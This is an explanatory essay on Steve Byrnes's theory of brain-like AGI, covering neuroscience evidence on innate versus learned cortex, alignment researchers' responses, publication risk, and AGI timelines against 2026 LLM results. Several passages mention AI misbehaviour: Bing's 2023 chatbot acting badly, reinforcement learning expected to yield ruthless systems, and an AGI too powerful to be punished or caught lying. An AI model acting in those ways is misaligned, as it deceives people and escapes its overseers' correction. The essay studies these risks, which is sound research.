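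Byrnes places four researchers on the other side: the evolutionary psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who believe in innate cognitive modules, and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. He adds that Anthony Zador's 2019 critique of pure learning discusses innateness for the brain as a whole, without distinguishing the cortex from the brainstem. The distinction matters because a foal walking soon after birth is consistent with Byrnes's view if its brainstem controls the walking.

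One argument for innate knowledge in the cortex is that it would make learning more efficient. A commenter on Byrnes's post asked why evolution wouldn't have given the cortex a head start, since edges have been part of the visual world for as long as there have been eyes, and every animal would otherwise have to learn them again. There is also a lot to learn in little time, and language is the classic example. Children pick it up easily and soon produce sentences they have never heard, which suggests to many linguists that they are born with some of its structure.

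Byrnes answers that a system can learn quickly without innate knowledge if its design suits the world. An image-recognition network may start with random weights, but its wiring favours patterns among neighbouring pixels. He also cites a 2023 paper by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex has no control over a newborn's eye, face, head and limb movements and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. Still, he is suspicious of studies of newborns. Two respected books state as fact that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, but newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music.

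Byrnes has also developed his 2020 argument that random encoding leaves evolution nowhere to store knowledge. He now bases it on granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations before passing them on. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them. He doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify each connection, so he thinks the local wiring is random. He notes that genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of similar cells.

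This argument is stronger for the cerebellum than for the cortex. The commenter replied that neighbouring cells in the cortex's input layer respond to similar things, so even random local wiring would produce a pattern that evolution could use. When researchers keep an animal's eyelids shut from birth, its visual cortex also still develops cells that respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle.

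Byrnes asked whether this would happen without retinal waves, the bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before an animal can see. The commenter said that blocking the waves damages the visual cortex about as much as being born without eyes does. So the cortex may well learn about edges before birth, from practice signals that the retina generates by itself. But that makes Byrnes's claim harder to test, because a skill present at birth no longer refutes it. If the practice signals evolved for this purpose and reliably produce the same result, there is little difference between learned and innate knowledge.

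### Monkeys that never saw a face

The most direct experiment concerns faces. Adult monkeys and humans have patches of visual cortex that respond more to faces than to other things. These patches are in nearly the same place in every individual, which appears to be a result of evolution. Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, review a study they published with colleagues in 2017, in which they raised macaques from birth without letting them see a face. The carers wore masks but left their hands and bodies visible, and dividers hid the other monkeys in the room.

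After a year, brain scans showed no face patches. The patches for hands, bodies and scenes had developed in their usual places, so the monkeys' visual cortex had not simply failed to mature. When free to choose, the monkeys looked at hands, whereas ordinary monkeys looked at faces. Even after they eventually saw faces, their face patches never became as strong as normal.

Brains can develop regions for things evolution can't have prepared them for. Young monkeys that learned to tell human symbols apart developed patches for symbols, also in consistent places. People who played a lot of Pokémon as children have regions that respond to its characters.

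These results support learning from scratch for the categories they test, but they don't show that the cortex starts out empty. Arcaro and Livingstone report that a newborn macaque's visual cortex already contains orderly maps, in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the field of view. Parts of the maps that cover the centre of gaze already favour small, curved shapes, and the researchers think this is why face patches later form there.

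Byrnes can class the maps as wiring. His definition depends on whether the cortex's output is already useful to the animal, which a scan of its responses doesn't show. But if the bias towards curves helps a newborn see, part of its cortex is useful before it has seen anything, and Byrnes would have to attribute that to retinal waves or allow an exception.

In their review, Arcaro and Livingstone also favour uniformity, because they believe that the same few rules lay out maps across the whole cortex. Their evidence is strongest for the senses and movement, and they acknowledge that they are speculating about some higher areas. People born blind respond to the touch of a face in roughly the region where sighted people respond to the sight of one, and some researchers conclude that the region is innately for faces. Arcaro and Livingstone suggest instead that the brain's maps of touch and vision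 line up, which links the face on the body map to the centre of the visual field.

Infant monkeys seem to be born with an interest in faces. *Face processing in animal models*, a review, describes Japanese macaques that still preferred faces after several months without seeing any. The midbrain face detector in Byrnes's theory would explain this. It is less clear why the monkeys in the 2017 study preferred hands after a year. Perhaps the detector matters only early in life, or a year of watching hands taught them to find hands more interesting.

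Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every image containing a face from the training set of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. The network still developed units that responded mainly to faces, though less exclusively than usual, and it could still tell faces apart. So even if the monkeys had grown face patches, this would not have proved that the patches were innate, because a general learner can acquire them from other objects.

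### Who sets the goals

Adam Marblestone, who co-wrote the 2014 case against uniformity with two others, has become the most prominent supporter of Byrnes's theory in neuroscience. He once worked on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team and now runs Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up scientific projects. In a 2025 article in *Asterisk* magazine, he called Byrnes's work "a remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature" and described the structure of the cortex as relatively simple and consistent. But he has not fully accepted uniformity. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025) whether the cortex runs a universal learning algorithm, he said that nobody knows.

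Marblestone is drawn to Byrnes's account of goals. With Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording, he had already proposed in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions, rules that score how well a system is doing, to train different parts of the cortex at different ages.

He also credits a 2012 paper by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman with a version of the idea. Their computer model of an infant starts with an innate sensitivity to events in which one thing makes another move. It labels the mover as a probable hand and so learns to recognise hands. It also has an innate face detector to find the eyes, and a built-in assumption that people look towards their hands. From these crude cues it learns to tell where someone is looking, a concept that nobody built in. Byrnes himself added the Thought Assessor.

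Marblestone's main biological evidence is a 2023 atlas of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. A hardwired reflex needs particular neurons to connect to particular other neurons without any learning. Marblestone thinks they do so mainly through distinctive proteins, so each such circuit needs its own cell types, while a learning system can grow by adding more cells of the same few types.

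The atlas is consistent with the idea that the brain's innate complexity lies mostly outside the cortex. But the hypothalamus and brainstem also keep the body running, and they would need many cell types for that even if they played no part in training the cortex. The cortex's short list of cell types also doesn't prove that it is uniform. Marblestone and his co-authors had themselves argued in 2014 that cells that look alike could carry different molecular tags and form different connections in different areas.

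Studies of behaviour give more direct evidence that the hypothalamus holds social drives, at least in mice. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found others that control when mice mate. These studies don't show how such a drive could become attached to a learned idea, such as the good opinion of a colleague.

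A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons, which carry a reward-like signal, respond according to whether a note came closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the signal is suppressed. So this signal depends on a learned memory and on the social situation, much as Byrnes's theory requires. Marblestone suggests that the bird has something like a Thought Assessor for matching the older bird's song. Byrnes is more cautious and says he doesn't know which circuits make the comparison.

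Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each signalling to its own compartment of the fly's learning centre. Marblestone takes this as a sign that brains have long trained many predictors in parallel. The fly is a good precedent for the general design, but it has no cortex, so evidence from flies can't confirm the human version.

Paul Middlebrooks, a neuroscientist who interviewed Byrnes for Brain Inspired's *BI 151 Steve Byrnes* (2022), doubted that hardwired rules could be subtle enough. Byrnes's example was envying a friend, Rita, for winning a trophy. Middlebrooks pointed out that he might envy Rita if she had just beaten him at bowling, but feel glad for her if he had won the last three times. He added that what people find rewarding changes as they grow up.

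Byrnes agreed that envy depends on context. He said the adult emotion mixes innate drives with a lifetime of experience and culture, and that those drives may not match any English word. This answer is reasonable, but it doesn't give researchers a clear idea of what to look for in the hypothalamus. They would have to infer the innate drives from emotions that experience has already reshaped.

Marblestone acknowledges the same difficulty. He told Patel that the theory is "very speculative" and that it is hard to say what the next experiment should be, or how a graduate student could get a paper out of it. In Asterisk, he wrote that testing Byrnes's more specific proposals without a better map of the brain would be something of a fishing expedition. He wants large brain-mapping projects to come first, and he expects even those to take more than a few years to produce results.

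## Does the framework help to make AI safe? Alignment researchers' views

Some alignment researchers adopted Byrnes's ideas before neuroscientists had tested them. In 2021 Cameron Berg, then in a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, summarised the framework and extended it. He took from Byrnes the division between a cortex that learns and a fixed system that steers it, and the plan of giving an AGI drives like those behind human social behaviour. Berg was more favourable to brain-like AGI than Byrnes, who studies it because someone may build it whether or not that is wise. Berg thought a superintelligent machine that resembled a brain would be less likely to come into conflict with people than one unlike any familiar mind.

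Berg's own contribution concerns what Byrnes calls the first-person problem. An AGI might watch many people get into trouble for lying and conclude only that lying is bad for those people. Berg's example of how humans avoid this is a student who sees a classmate caught cheating in a test. The student works out what the classmate was doing, reads the embarrassment on his face and feels some of it too, which makes cheating less attractive to the student.

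Berg suggested that the first step may be a form of inverse reinforcement learning, or inferring goals from behaviour. To take invented numbers, suppose that 5% of students cheat, and that one cheat in five leaves the room five times during a test, but only one honest student in 500 does. Of 10,000 students, 100 cheats and 19 honest students will leave that often, so the probability that a student who does so is a cheat is 100/119, or about 84%.

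An observer can use this calculation to work out what someone wants without having any reason to care, and sociopaths, as Byrnes describes them, can do it perfectly well. The safety of Berg's scheme depends on the shared feeling, and he left open which algorithm would produce it. Byrnes's Sympathy Reward is a later attempt to answer that question.

### Would copying human steering be enough?

Berg assumed that the brain's steering works well enough to be worth copying. A reader of the 2020 essay had already questioned this assumption, saying that Byrnes seemed to presuppose that the subcortex succeeds.

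Byrnes called this a fair point and gave two answers. The cautious answer was that engineers could refine the brain's methods even if they work badly, and that anyone trying to prove cortex-like AI hopelessly dangerous would also have to understand these methods. The bolder answer was that copying them might solve the problem. An AGI could care about people for the same underlying reasons that people do, and its designers could make it less jealous and more cautious. He suggested a threshold of an AGI at least as wise and kind as Paul Christiano or Carl Shulman, two researchers whom Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI, had said he would more or less trust with the universe.

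Byrnes immediately added that the drives might not work without a human body, and that a political campaign might demand that developers put jealousy and self-interest back in to make the machines "more human". He also did not know whether a wise and benevolent person would stay that way after becoming much more intelligent.

The last and most serious doubt is whether human social drives would still work in an AGI far more powerful than the people around it, who could not punish it. These drives work tolerably well among people of roughly equal power who can punish one another. The closest thing to a test without those limits is the history of absolute rulers, which is not encouraging. Byrnes's later notes on pride and honesty discuss the same difficulty, including the worry that an AGI need never fear being found out, but he has not resolved it.

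### The risk of publishing

Another reader asked in 2020 whether Byrnes should withhold parts of his research, since explaining how the cortex learns could help someone build the brain-like AGI he fears. Byrnes replied that he had some ideas about the details of the cortical algorithm that he hadn't seen in the literature, and did not plan to post or pursue them. He had once shown a draft to two or so people as a precaution, and they saw no problem with it. He considered his contribution to reverse-engineering the cortex negligible compared with that of people who had worked on it full-time for decades, and he hoped he was contributing more to safety. He also said he would welcome a board to review his riskier posts, if anyone wanted to set one up.

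The same concern is why Byrnes wants neuroscientists to understand the steering circuits before the cortex. But he also says that some innate drives, such as curiosity, may be necessary for intelligence to develop at all. If so, understanding the steering circuits would also reveal part of how to build brain-like AGI.

Byrnes later gave another reason for caution in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He predicts that once researchers understand in outline how the brain figures things out, some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will quickly supply the details. If that is right, publishing a good outline could be very dangerous. Byrnes's own work outlines how the brain operates, although he leaves the cortical algorithm vague. He hopes that the people searching for that algorithm will keep failing until there is a much better safety plan.

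### Will powerful AI be brain-like?

The framework matters much less for safety if nobody builds a brain-like AGI. Most safety researchers work on large language models (LLMs), which developers first train to predict human text and then adjust with more training. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance expect LLMs to lead smoothly to superintelligence, AI that can figure things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of algorithm.

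Byrnes argues that there is a powerful general learning algorithm that AI researchers have not found yet. His main evidence is the cortex, which consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Nobody knows how it works. A fairly small genome specifies the whole brain, yet people with that same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. A person can also learn to pilot an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without anyone redesigning their brain.

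Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousandth of the computation used to train LLMs in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a thousandth would be about 2 × 10²². He thinks that once this new kind of AI did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could build such a system, and governments could not stop them by monitoring large data centres. Safety methods would have to be ready before the technology looked impressive.

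These numbers depend on Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes, and the existence of the cortex doesn't establish any of the numbers. One commenter complained that Byrnes supported his most controversial claims only with intuition.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made the most detailed objection. He expects the first versions of any new paradigm to be inefficient, so companies will run them in huge data centres. He thinks companies will automate much of AI research this way more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the new method with LLMs or train it on human data. Both would make progress more gradual and give safety researchers weaker systems to study first. Greenblatt added that a simple idea can take a long time to perfect, as with modern LLMs, whose core could be explained in thirty pages but took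 many years to develop.

They also disagreed about AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Byrnes uses it as his model for brain-like AGI because reaching the level of a skilled human was hard, but going far beyond that took little more. Greenblatt estimated that ten times as much computation improves such a program by two to four standard deviations of human skill. On that basis, going from a skilled player to one far above the world champion takes about 30 to 300 times as much computation. That increase is easy to obtain for a board game, but a company that already fills its data centres might need years to get 300 times as much.

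Byrnes doubted that imitation would help a brain-like system. He imagined a woman, Alice, with an added module that made her repeat whatever she had heard Bob say in the same situation. Without the module, she would say "huh?" when she didn't understand Bob, and Byrnes thought the module would hinder her learning. Greenblatt replied that engineers need only some way of using human data, not that particular one. The Alice example shows that a crude way of adding imitation would fail, but it doesn't rule out others.

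Another commenter argued that, because evolution proceeds by small steps, each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. If there are, say, 20 separate innovations, researchers might find a few, build a mediocre AGI and need a long time to find the rest. Byrnes answered that his claim covers only the period after a system first does something impressive that LLMs can't, and that most of the parts would have to be in place by then. This reply is consistent, but it means his theory predicts almost no visible warning, so the lack of any sign of brain-like AGI can't count against it.

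A reader who had modelled the basal ganglia suggested that AGI might be an LLM with some extra parts. To this reader, the cortex and an LLM seem to do much the same thing, building a large predictive model of the world, but LLMs lack an equivalent of the subcortex. Byrnes's view is almost the reverse. He had told someone else that the cortex is the essential ingredient, and that LLM developers already know about whatever else would be useful to them. If the reader is right, Byrnes's research on steering could apply to LLMs sooner than he expects.

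### How long a new paradigm might take

Some people would find comfort in Byrnes's view that LLMs won't reach AGI. One commenter argued that if he is right, there is no strong reason to expect anything better within ten years, since neuroscientists have long searched for the brain's core algorithm without success. Another replied that experiments have become cheap. On one rough estimate, a training run with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. Even so, the second commenter put the chance of AGI within a decade at only about 20% if LLM progress stalled.

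In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander used Lindy's Law to estimate how soon the next AI breakthrough might come. Lindy's Law is a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. In its usual mathematical form, if *a* years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years for the next is *a*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer, the design behind LLMs, was nine years old, so the chance of waiting more than three more years for an equally large advance is 9/12, and the chance that it comes sooner is 25%. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dated to 2010, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within about five years.

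These figures are enough to make Alexander's point that "LLMs aren't enough" does not mean "AGI is far away". They are weaker as a forecast of AGI, because the next big advance may not be the one that AGI requires. Byrnes's range, "probably 5 to 25 years", is no shorter than Alexander's. The two men differ more over where the breakthrough would happen. Alexander expects large companies to try new designs when LLMs stop improving and continue from where the LLMs stopped, while Byrnes expects a small group to start almost unnoticed.

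### What LLMs learn by imitation

Byrnes's case against LLMs is that they get most of their abilities from imitative learning, which means training a system to output what humans output. An LLM learns to predict the next piece of a text, then outputs its prediction as its answer. Companies now add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. In a July 2026 post, Byrnes argued that imitation still contributes far more.

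He illustrated this by counting doublings in the chance of success. Suppose an untrained network would complete a task once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, and imitation raises this to once in 1,000, a 10⁹⁷-fold improvement, or about 322 doublings. If reinforcement learning then raises the success rate from 0.1% to 90%, it adds only about ten more. Byrnes acknowledged that those last ten make the difference between a useless product and a very useful one.

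For evidence, he cited experiments in which models without this reinforcement learning, given up to about 1,000 attempts, could usually solve the same problems as models with it. He warned that these experiments used older, open models. Researchers at Nvidia, however, reported that long reinforcement training produced solutions that the original model never found. Byrnes suspected that long problems explained the difference. If a solution takes 20 correct steps and a model gets each right 10% of the time, it succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts. If training raises that rate to 95% per step, the model succeeds in more than a third of attempts, which looks like a new ability even though it could already take every step.

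A system that imitates people picks up human faults along with human decency. Microsoft's Bing chatbot of 2023, which Byrnes describes as a product of pure imitation, behaved badly in a very human way. Reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that scores well, so Byrnes expects it to produce ruthless systems. On this view, LLMs are easier to align than a brain-like AGI would be, but each further round of reinforcement learning weakens the decency they learned from people.

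One commenter objected that counting information is a poor way to judge danger. Nearly all the facts in an LLM come from human text, but a much smaller change could alter its goals and its way of reasoning. Byrnes largely agreed and conceded that he couldn't work out from first principles how fast the dilution happens. So his argument gives a reason to watch reinforcement learning closely, but it doesn't show that today's models are safe.

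He also thinks that imitation can't teach continual learning, the ability to keep learning permanently while in use, as brains do. An LLM's weights normally stay fixed after training. To imitate someone who spends years learning a new field, it would have to predict what that person will think after millions of small changes in the brain. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to make that prediction is to run a learning process that makes millions of real changes to the weights, which would mean the system was itself learning rather than imitating someone who learns.

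An LLM can also keep notes in its context window, the text it can process at once. Byrnes expects this to fail when the notes contain many interrelated concepts that were missing from its training data. He therefore denies that a population of LLMs sealed off for the equivalent of a century could build new sciences, as a human society could.

The obvious remedy is to train LLMs on their own discoveries. Byrnes agrees that this would be real continual learning, but he doesn't believe it would work for long. When a reader pointed to a new system that seemed to make mathematical progress this way, Byrnes noted that it relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one. He said that time would tell on the larger question. His argument is convincing for a model with frozen weights, but it leaves open the engineering question of whether companies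 can add a good method of updating them.

### The results of autumn 2026

Byrnes had already softened his claims before the autumn. In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira in early 2026, he said he no longer predicted that LLMs would "plateau", because they could keep improving in some respects while remaining weaker than the brain in others. He admitted that their progress would have surprised him, but said they still struggled where they had no human work to draw on.

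OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

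On 24 November OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in optimisation. Sophie Huiberts, who studies the subject, calls them the field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). One solution is an algorithm for linear programming, the task of finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are linear. The number of arithmetic steps it takes grows only moderately with the number of variables and limits, and doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other is a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path along the edges connects any two corners of a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. The disproof passed a check in Lean, and the mathematician Gil Kalai wrote about it in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026).

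In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes described existing human knowledge as a natural ceiling for imitation, beyond which it was unclear how to make AI much better. He also used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, to show that a discovery can escape people for a long time despite a million-dollar prize. A proof made with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026, so the ceiling, taken literally, no longer holds. The proof also weakens his prediction that LLMs will be no more than a handy research tool in the search for the next paradigm, although he had added that he would worry about that paradigm whoever found it.

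A narrower version of Byrnes's claim is consistent with the autumn results. In the discussion of his July post, he said that mathematicians could understand earlier AI proofs with concepts they already had or could find in textbooks, whereas people built modern number theory layer upon layer over two centuries. He had also said in July that LLMs do best where they have both human examples and checkable rewards, and the autumn results answered questions that humans had posed, in a field where computers can check many of the answers. But he also said he found it hard to turn his proposed limit on LLMs into concrete predictions. Until he does, he can accommodate almost any single theorem by calling it a small enough step.

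Games that a model has never seen test more directly how it handles novelty. In the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, an AI must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without written instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between requests. So in a short game, saved reasoning can substitute for much of the learning. Byrnes's claim is about concepts accumulated over years, which the benchmark doesn't test.

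The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent managed 2.5% at the time. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Unlike many mathematics problems, many of these projects have no answer that a computer can check, so the rise is harder for Byrnes to explain by checkable rewards. However, clients' briefs and finished examples do give an LLM plenty to imitate.

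Byrnes's own test is much harder. He asks whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help. An agent that still falls short on 59% of freelance projects is probably not close. Running a company also requires years of learning about one business, which he thinks LLMs can't do. The drawback is that an AI could become very dangerous long before passing this test.

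An OpenAI researcher makes this point in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*. He agrees with the critics that LLMs need an extraordinary amount of data and learn only superficially after training, but he no longer thinks these weaknesses meaningfully limit the risk. Byrnes leans towards thinking that LLMs could not wipe out humanity, and is more confident that they could not run the world afterwards. He still encourages others to work on LLM safety and wants much more of it.

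Byrnes (2026) wrote in *My AGI safety research* on 4 December 2026 that the main danger he works on is the same as in 2019, namely that someone will discover the learning algorithm centred on the cortex. He still considers this algorithm different from LLMs and more powerful.
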